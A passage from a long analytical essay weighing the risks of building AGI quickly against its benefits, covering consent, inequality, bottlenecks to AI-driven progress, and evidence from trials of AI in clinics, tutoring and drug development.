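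Denkenberger is right about the stakes, but that doesn't show that a pause would help, because the stakes are just as large if a pause makes lasting human control less likely. So Barnett's doubts about prediction still have some force. But they also apply to his own side, as another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, pointed out, because someone who says that the harms are unknowable can't treat the benefits as guaranteed. By Guthmann's estimate, a new drug needs at least seven years to win approval, so an AGI that arrived in 2030 would not much change the medicines people take until the early 2040s.

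### Duties to people whom we could save now

These arguments all add up gains and losses, but many people don't think morality is only a matter of adding these up. A researcher who walks past a drowning child because she is late for her job in AI safety has done something wrong, even if her work that morning was worth more on average than one life.

Greaves and MacAskill try to show that their conclusion holds without simply adding up everyone's interests. They argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option, unless it requires a serious wrong or a great personal sacrifice. One of their examples is a British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. He would have made almost no difference to any one person's safety, yet he may have had a duty to go. They concede in a note that none of their examples involves leaving many identified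 people to die, and that this difference may matter.

It matters less for bed nets than for the drowning child, because nobody can tell which children a net will save. Still, nets and AI safety spread their benefits very differently. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on nets would save 250,000 people, most of them young children in places where malaria is common. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the same sum spent on AI safety would lower everyone's risk of death by one in 100,000. Some people think a large benefit to a few cannot be outweighed by a very small benefit to each of many. They have a reason to buy the nets, and the same reason to object to Ines, who would stop buying them because AGI is coming.

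### Risk without consent

Häggström asks for the support of most of the world's people, not all of them. Requiring everyone's consent would also forbid driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. We accept driving because the risk to each person is small and nearly everybody benefits from roads. Careless drivers also have to compensate the people they injure. A risk of several percent that everyone will die is not small, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

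Supporters of building AGI quickly can answer that nobody has asked dying patients whether they consent to a pause. This has some force, and a government that orders a pause owes those patients a good reason. But most of us think that launching AGI, which exposes them to a danger somebody else has made, needs a stronger justification than a pause, which leaves them with an illness they already have.

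A vote would not fully solve the problem. Small children and people not yet born could not take part, so a majority in favour would be gambling partly with other people's lives. Even longtermists have a reason to avoid this gamble. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the long-term good justifies atrocities, partly because another route to a similar result almost always exists. If a slower and safer path leads to much the same future, there is little excuse for imposing a large risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

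### Who gains and who pays

Bostrom assumes that everyone would get the cure for ageing when he claims that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from building AGI quickly. His critics can reply that the poor would face the same danger as everyone else, while a few companies and their shareholders would own the gains.

Suppose a poor farmer has 40 years left to live and would live for 1,400 years if he got the cure. In Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching, he can accept a 97 percent risk of death if he is certain to get it. That limit falls to 25 percent if his chance of getting the cure is 1 percent, and to about 3 percent if his chance is one in a thousand. An investor of the same age who is certain to get the cure can still accept 97 percent, so when access is this unequal, the farmer has good reason to wait and the investor does not.

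Vaccines and bed nets are cheap and still don't reach every child who needs them, so it is reasonable to expect unequal access to AGI's benefits too. Supporters can reply that the falling price of AI may give anyone with a phone a good medical adviser, though patients would still need a way to get drugs. If AGI did produce enormous wealth, its owners could share it with little loss of happiness. Bostrom noted in 2003 that Bill Gates doesn't seem to be dramatically happier than many people with far less money. A binding promise to share the gains, made before AGI is launched, would therefore greatly strengthen the argument that building it quickly helps the poor.

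### Torres and Gebru

The philosopher Émile Torres, one of longtermism's harshest critics, replies in *A Harmful Idea* to a defence of it by Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In one of Torres's examples, Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, while Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If all that matters is total welfare, their acts are equally bad, but almost everyone would think Joey's is much worse. This is a strong objection to counting people who are never born as losses. It doesn't affect the argument for protecting people who will exist anyway, and Torres too wants to spare future generations from nuclear waste.

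Balwit complains that Torres quotes selectively. For example, Bostrom's "priority number one, two, three and four" applied only to standard utilitarians, and Balwit says Bostrom isn't one. Torres answers that the criticism is of the view, not of Bostrom.

They also disagree about Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country might do more for future generations than saving one in a poor country. Torres has argued that this claim could support white supremacy. Balwit replies that it takes up three sentences of a 198-page thesis, and that Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars a year to fight global poverty while earning about $20,000. His giving reflects well on him, but neither point addresses the claim itself. A longtermist can say that Beckstead was comparing the side effects of saving people, not their worth. Even so, a health service that followed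 his reasoning would let poor children die first, which many people would take as evidence against it.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the name TESCREAL for a group of seven beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, they try to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's prejudices persist among people building AGI, that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

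Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes these beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. We can infer very little from it about how fast someone wants to build AI. In 2003 Bostrom would have accepted a 10-million-year delay for a one-percentage-point gain in safety, while Andreessen, whose techno-optimism overlaps with several of the seven beliefs, compares slowing AI to murder. The history of an idea also can't show that it is false. The charge that AI systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power is more serious, and its importance doesn't depend on any link between the builders' beliefs and eugenics.

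Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. Guy Raveh made a similar suggestion to Barnett, citing AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnett replied that better medical AI would not be enough. He argued that more medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed an industry that could make liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI to help far more, though he accepts that its broad abilities also make it dangerous. If he is right, building only narrow tools will delay some cures. It would also spare everyone the risk of an AGI launch that most people never agreed to.

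## What more intelligence can and cannot fix

Barnett's point about MRI scanners and liquid helium also counts against the Hail Mary case, because even a genius with complete plans for a scanner would have had to wait for the helium. How much AGI could help with a problem depends on what else, besides intelligence, is required to solve it.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

The most detailed attempt to work out what more intelligence can fix is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. He starts from economists' observation that an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He suggests thinking about the marginal return to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

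He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even they would run into five limits:

- *The speed of the physical world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
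- *Complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around some of them, for example by testing on cells in a dish instead of on animals.

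Amodei's boldest claim is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue them at the same time. For these reasons, Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that it could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some must come before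 others.

CRISPR is good evidence that ingenuity has been scarce in biology. But a list of famous successes leaves out the clever ideas that failed for lack of data, so it probably makes intelligence look more decisive than it was. Amodei's forecast for cancer also goes further than his method supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling about 2 percent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64 to 87 percent over another 50 to 100 years, and the 95 percent cut he thinks possible would take almost 150 years.

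Other readers find Amodei too cautious. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, objects that he assumes, with almost no argument, that AI will stay only a little smarter than the best people for 5 to 10 years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but other factors would eventually limit its effect. He may be right about biology, where cells don't divide faster just because the AI studying them is smarter.

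### His forecasts since then

The 2024 essay counts its 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei thought powerful AI would probably arrive if AI kept improving at the same pace for another year or two, which would put the cures somewhere between 2032 and 2038. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was now calling for slower progress but still expected AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

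In November, in a video for people thinking of buying Anthropic's shares, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. Amodei's prediction in the video matches only the faster part of his earlier range. It is also more sweeping than his essay, in which he expected some rare cancers to persist and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

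The video is hard to reconcile with his own account of drug approval, which he says typically takes 7 to 8 years. Unless that changes, the drugs would have to enter human testing by about 2029. *MIT Technology Review* called the promise impossible for much the same reason, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). "Impossible" is too strong, since regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would normally have to run for years, because the disease develops over decades, whereas people catch COVID-19 within weeks of joining a trial.

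### One slow step

Suppose a treatment takes 20 years to go from idea to patient, with 6 years of research and 14 years of testing, approval and manufacturing. If AGI made the research instantaneous, the process would still take 14 years, so it would be only about 1.4 times as fast (20 ÷ 14). In general, if a step takes a share s of the total time, removing it makes the whole process 1 / (1 − s) times as fast.

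| Share of the time removed | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Making the research ten times as fast would make the process 1.37 times as fast, almost as fast as if the research were instantaneous. Applying more intelligence to research after that would speed up the process very little.

Amodei has two good replies. One is that the calculation only gives the wait for a single treatment. A hundred drugs can go through testing side by side, so patients might wait 14 years and then get a century's worth of medicine at once. That would be wonderful for their children but too late for someone who has five years to live. Companies would also need enough volunteers and hospitals to test all those drugs.

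The other reply is that AGI could shorten the remaining steps too. More effective drugs need smaller trials, because researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Amodei also expects AI to predict which doses are safe and to replace some of the untreated patients in a trial with a comparison group built from existing data. A scientific review described in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) found that AI could help researchers recruit patients and decide sooner whether a drug deserves more testing, but warned that people must validate these tools before trusting the promised savings. Validation takes time too, because regulators can learn whether a simulated trial is reliable only by comparing it with real ones.

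If AGI made research instantaneous and halved everything else, the 20 years would shrink to 7, making the process nearly three times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AGI would have to cut the other steps from 14 years to 2. Amodei doesn't expect this to happen by itself, and warns that without reform, the approval system couldn't keep up with all the new drugs. So people who expect AGI soon have more reason than anyone else to improve trials and health services now, because these will soon be what delays treatment.

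### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They call a part of a system a weak link if improving the other parts cannot make up for its poor performance. In 1986, for example, the failure of one rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although the shuttle's other parts were among the best engineers had ever made.

In a simple model of this kind, the formula for the drug also gives the economy's output. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. Output would double if machines could do half of all work without limit, and rise a hundredfold if they could do 99 percent of it. Because most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not take off until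 machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

History partly supports this. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore come gradually, as machines keep improving at the tasks they have taken over.

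They forecast that AI would make output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth might become visible only after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026). In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, which would double the economy in under six years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30 percent, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The economist Daron Acemoglu, at the other extreme, estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026).

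Acemoglu's estimate has little bearing on AGI, because he assumes that AI can profitably take over only a limited share of tasks. The history of computers is also an imperfect guide, since they took over a much narrower range of tasks than AGI could. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads quickly enough.

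Physical work and checking might both remain weak links after AGI. Physical work includes tasks such as nursing or hanging a bed net. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would still have jobs in a world of unlimited computing power if there were even one essential physical task that machines could never do. "Never" is a strong assumption, since AGI might design better robots, but somebody would still have to build them. As for checking, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the main limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI has done. Computers can check many mathematical proofs, which may help explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, but they can't check a cancer drug that way.

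Bottlenecks could also slow the arrival of superintelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that if only people can do some AI research tasks, and the share of such tasks shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually determine how fast the research advances.

Jones's most troubling point for the Hail Mary case is that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that is superb at programming and mediocre at everything else cannot end malaria, but it could help a criminal hack a virus laboratory. In that case, people would face much of the risk years before they saw most of the benefits.

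### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays of another kind. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Invention can be very fast, but diffusion usually takes decades, especially where mistakes can kill. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings around the new motors. More recently, software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

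In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied that people were taking up AI much faster than earlier technologies, even in careful professions such as medicine. AGI also differs from electricity because it might redesign the factory and train the staff, which a motor could not do.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed about how soon it might arrive. Even then, some causes of slow diffusion would remain, because patients would still have to agree to treatment and parliaments would still have to vote. Programmers' enthusiasm for AI is therefore weak evidence that a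 new medicine would quickly reach a village without a clinic.

### Knowledge, delivery and conflict

More intelligence should help most where people lack knowledge. For example, researchers still don't understand what causes Alzheimer's disease. Amodei thinks better tools for measuring what happens in the brain could reveal the cause, and that prevention might then be fairly simple. Problems like this are the strongest argument for the Hail Mary case, although trials would still take time.

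Malaria and hunger persist mainly because money is short and medicine and food don't reach everyone who needs them. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone. More intelligence can still help by producing inventions that make delivery much easier. Amodei mentions a malaria vaccine that people would need only once, and genetic changes that would spread through wild mosquitoes and wipe them out. Either would spare health workers from treating the same people repeatedly. Better planning could also make existing programmes cheaper.

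But even Amodei guesses that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Ines, the trustee who wanted to end the malaria grant because AGI was coming, would need them to arrive much faster.

He is less confident about poverty than about disease, because economies are complex and corruption keeps countries poor. He puts average income at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20 percent a year, which would raise average income in sub-Saharan Africa to about $12,400 after ten years. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the late twentieth century managed about 10 percent. At that rate, the region's average income would reach only $5,200, or 7 percent of the American figure today. Both outcomes would be great improvements, but neither would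 end poverty in a decade.

Wars and disputes over who gets what are a different kind of problem, because the people involved want incompatible things. If two countries claim the same province, giving each a cleverer adviser may only make both better at fighting for it. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and could make propaganda and surveillance far more effective. He is very hopeful about medicine, but his account of AGI, one of the most optimistic, does not support the claim that AGI would end war.

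Most problems have several causes, and more intelligence may fix only some of them. A famine may start with a crop disease that nobody understands, get worse because a government cannot afford imports, and kill most of its victims because an army has blocked the roads. AGI might deal with the crop disease in a month but have no effect on the army.

### Agreeing on the goal

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that some people's hope that AI could rise above politics and find the best answer is circular. An AI can optimise only after somebody has told it what to aim for, and political disagreements are usually about the aim.

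Rehak compares three uses of AI. A factory can use it to predict when a machine will break down, and hardly anyone will object to the goal or the method. A school can use it to help children learn, which is a popular goal, but parents may object if the system records everything their children do. A government that asks AI for "better" decisions hasn't stated a goal, because its citizens disagree about what would be better. World hunger is one of the harder cases. Rehak asks whether an AI working on it should consider cancelling debts, changing trade treaties or giving food away, and who should pay.

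Suppose a government has enough money to feed either 50,000 hungry people in a port or 20,000 starving people in the mountains, where transport costs more. An AI could check those figures, predict how many people would die under each plan and perhaps find a cheaper route. If the government still cannot feed both groups, somebody has to decide whether to help more people or those in greater need. The dispute over how fast to build AGI is similar, because no calculation can settle whether future generations count.

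Rehak's objection has limits, since people often agree enough to start work on a problem. Almost nobody wants children to die of malaria, and a health ministry doesn't need a complete theory of justice to buy a good vaccine. A new invention can also get around a disagreement by being better for everyone. If a vaccine costs ten cents, rich countries have much less reason to argue about who should pay for it. So the objection is strong when one group can gain only at another's expense, but weaker when an invention would leave nobody worse off.

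### Plenty, advice and negotiation

Advocates can answer that AGI would also ease conflicts of interest. Countries with plenty of cheap energy would have less reason to fight over oil. Good advice might stop leaders from starting wars they would lose. Amodei adds that AI could help citizens find compromises, and that richer and healthier people have loosely tended to prefer democracy.

These hopes are reasonable for some conflicts. In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight, since war is costly and both sides would do better to agree on the result in advance. He gave three main reasons. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, so they disagree about who would win. They may not trust each other to keep an agreement, especially if one is growing stronger. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a holy site.

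AGI could help with the first by giving both sides a more accurate picture, if they trusted it and were willing to share their secrets. It could help a little with the second by monitoring treaties. But building AGI could also make the second much worse, as Goldstein and Salib's worry about a Chinese first strike suggests. Material abundance would do little to settle disputes over holy sites, or over status, since only one country can be the most powerful.

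Amodei's plan for peace relies more on strength than on abundance. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in powerful AI, keep the best chips from its rivals, and offer the benefits to countries that support it. Rivals might accept the offer, but they might instead see the plan as a threat and race harder, which would make it more difficult for anyone to build AGI carefully.

### Who would control it

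AGI could also give far more power to fewer people. Rehak compares large AI systems to nuclear power stations, since only rich and powerful organisations can build and run them, while everyone else rents access. Amodei warns that AI could produce extremely fast growth together with extreme inequality, which might be hard to undo. He also fears a sudden seizure of power, because an army of drones could obey an unlawful order that human soldiers might refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for so much power.

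He proposes taxes on AI companies, income support and legal limits on automated weapons. These measures could help, but people would have to pass them early, and through the same political systems that have so far failed to end hunger. Poor people have often won a larger share of wealth by striking, voting or refusing to fight, and this worked partly because the powerful needed their labour. A government or company that could replace its workers and soldiers with machines would have less reason to bargain.

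## What AI has so far done for health, science and poverty

Amodei's forecasts concern an AI that nobody has built yet. Weaker systems are already used in clinics, classrooms and laboratories, and researchers have tested a few of them in randomised trials. These trials give the best kind of evidence because chance decides who gets the AI, so the people with and without it should otherwise be much alike. They are still rare in poor countries, and the main ones tested models that are now old.

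### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often do the work of a family doctor. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, which checks their notes during a visit and flags likely mistakes. It ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

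*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of the tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinical officer had the AI and 2.0 percent of the other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but this could easily be chance, since the true effect is probably between 13 fewer failures and one more.

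The model cost about 4 cents a patient to run. If it really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each costs $8 to prevent, not counting software and training. Clinical officers with the tool also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. Even a small benefit would therefore justify using it, but the trial was too small to detect one.

The clinical officers with AI did write better notes. Reviewers who read the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records from officers with AI. But these officers were no better at choosing antibiotics, avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs, or spotting high blood pressure and malnutrition. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, had more hopeful results. It found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent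 fewer treatment errors with the tool. Those results are now harder to interpret, because doctors found the errors by reading the notes, and better notes can make the care look better than it was.

Many clinical officers also ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed only 20 percent and rejected 23 percent, and the experts considered most of their decisions about the warnings unjustified. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the earlier study, calls the difference between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap". A smarter model might earn more trust, but busy clinicians could still ignore its warnings.

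The tool may still help in rare, serious cases. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri who credits it with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. She said she would have sent the child home on any other day, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. One case cannot prove that the AI saves lives, and neither can the trial's results. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

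Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool might do more good in a rural clinic with lower standards. It might also do less good there, because the clinic may have no computer and few drugs to prescribe.

### Tutoring, business advice and cash

The results for education are more encouraging. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly offered secondary-school students six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The students' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Teachers supervised the lessons and the other students got no extra lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

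Henkel and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect, 0.37 standard deviations, for an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp. They compared schools in Ghana that used the tutor on top of their normal maths lessons with schools that had only the normal lessons. The study included about 1,000 pupils but only 11 schools, so a few unusually good schools could account for part of the difference.

In Turkey, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48 percent. When the researchers took it away for an exam, its users scored 17 percent worse than students who had no AI. The version with hints largely avoided this harm. Both versions used the same model, so the difference came from how people had designed the lessons.

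The closest test of whether cheap AI reduces poverty is a trial of business advice in Kenya. Otis and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 entrepreneurs either a GPT-4 business adviser or a standard printed guide. After five months, the AI had made no difference to business performance on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15 percent better with the AI, while struggling owners did about 8 percent worse. Struggling owners may have faced problems that advice could not solve, or may have been less able to tell good advice from bad.

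Governments can also use AI to decide who gets aid. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. Aiken and colleagues (2022) trained a model on phone records and satellite images to find them. They estimated from survey data, not a randomised trial, that the model wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than choosing by district or similar areas would have done. A full register of households would have done better still, but would have taken years to build. AI made an existing programme work better here, but the programme still depended on funding for the cash payments.

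### Rentosertib, from computer to patient

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the disease. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target, TNIK, and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks it. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), the company had a drug candidate within 18 months.

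New drugs usually go through three phases of testing. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it on many more patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a Phase 2 trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

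That is promising, because patients with this disease rarely improve. But the groups were so small that, by a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious medical problems during the trial, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Not all of these problems were side effects, and the researchers considered the drug safe and well tolerated, but the trial was too small to be sure.

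For comparison, the older drug nintedanib reduced the yearly loss of lung capacity by about 94 millilitres in one large trial and 125 in another, according to *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*. Rentosertib would be a real advance if its early result lasted for a year.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial. Most of the remaining dates come from the company's plan, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

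| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| About 18 months later | The company has a drug candidate |
| June 2025 | Researchers publish the Phase 2 results |
| September 2026 | The first patient joins the Phase 3 trial |
| November 2028 | The last patient joins |
| December 2029 | First Phase 3 results |
| September 2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

Discovery took 18 months, only 14 percent of the almost 11 years between choosing the target and the hoped-for approval. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, said that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If an AGI had done the discovery work in an afternoon, and nothing else had changed, the drug could reach the market in March 2029 instead of September 2030.

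Recruitment is the slowest part of the final trial. Insilico expects to take 26 months to enrol 320 patients, about 12 a month, although each will take the drug or placebo for only a year. GeneOnline reports that the trial will use 47 medical centres in China. More centres could speed up recruitment, but they would need money and staff, and patients would still have to agree to take part. Many people who have the disease today will have died by the time of approval.

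### Whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often

Success rates across many drugs are better evidence than the result for one drug, which might be luck. AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase 1, but whether they do better than other drugs after that is unclear. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, 80 to 90 percent of which passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2 their success rate fell to around 40 percent, which ProMarket calls the industry's ordinary rate.

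BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a more favourable reading from the data firm PitchBook, which puts the ordinary Phase 2 success rate at 29 percent. But PitchBook found that AI-focused companies had completed only 10 trials. Four successes in 10 trials would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, so we can't tell from this data whether AI helps at this stage.

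More evidence supports the Phase 1 result. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, found a 75 percent success rate over the latest three years for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies. If AI raised Phase 1 success from 50 to 85 percent and success rates in later phases stayed the same, companies would get 1.7 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. The gain would be much smaller if the ordinary Phase 1 rate is already about 70 percent, the figure the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives. Some of the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 may also be safe but ineffective, and would fail in Phase 2 at greater expense.

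AI has not yet made drug development faster overall. IQVIA found that development times across the industry had grown to match the longest of the past decade. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the result to a traffic jam at a toll booth, because AI produces more drug candidates but each must still be shown to work in patients.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Insilico's drug has a better claim, since Insilico used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, but it is further from approval.

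### AlphaFold

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and their shapes help determine what they do. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Decades of laboratory work had produced about 200,000 structures, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Its creators Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

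The Innovation Growth Lab, a science policy research group, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures. This suggests that AlphaFold's predictions aid experiments rather than just replacing them. But early adopters may have been more productive anyway, which a comparison without random assignment can't fully rule out.

The benefit to patients is harder to find. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs with AlphaFold's successors, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given a drug to a human by late November, according to the website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. The site's count stands at zero, though its standard is strict. It excludes treatments that help patients without curing them, and it doesn't count AlphaFold's role in speeding up other people's research. Still, six years after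 AlphaFold 2 astonished biologists in a competition, medicine has not visibly sped up.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In mathematics, AI went from solving hard school problems to famous research problems in little more than a year. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the pace of the best earlier year, when people solved four. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it in November with the help of unreleased Claude models.

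The largest batch came from OpenAI on 6 October. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the model solved or made progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the 4,000 problems. Forty-two percent of the 372 results came with proofs that a computer had checked line by line. OpenAI withdrew three others and repaired 14.

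The evidence suggests that AI is good at more than finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases. Counterexamples made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's results, and djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a slightly smaller share of AI's results than of people's.

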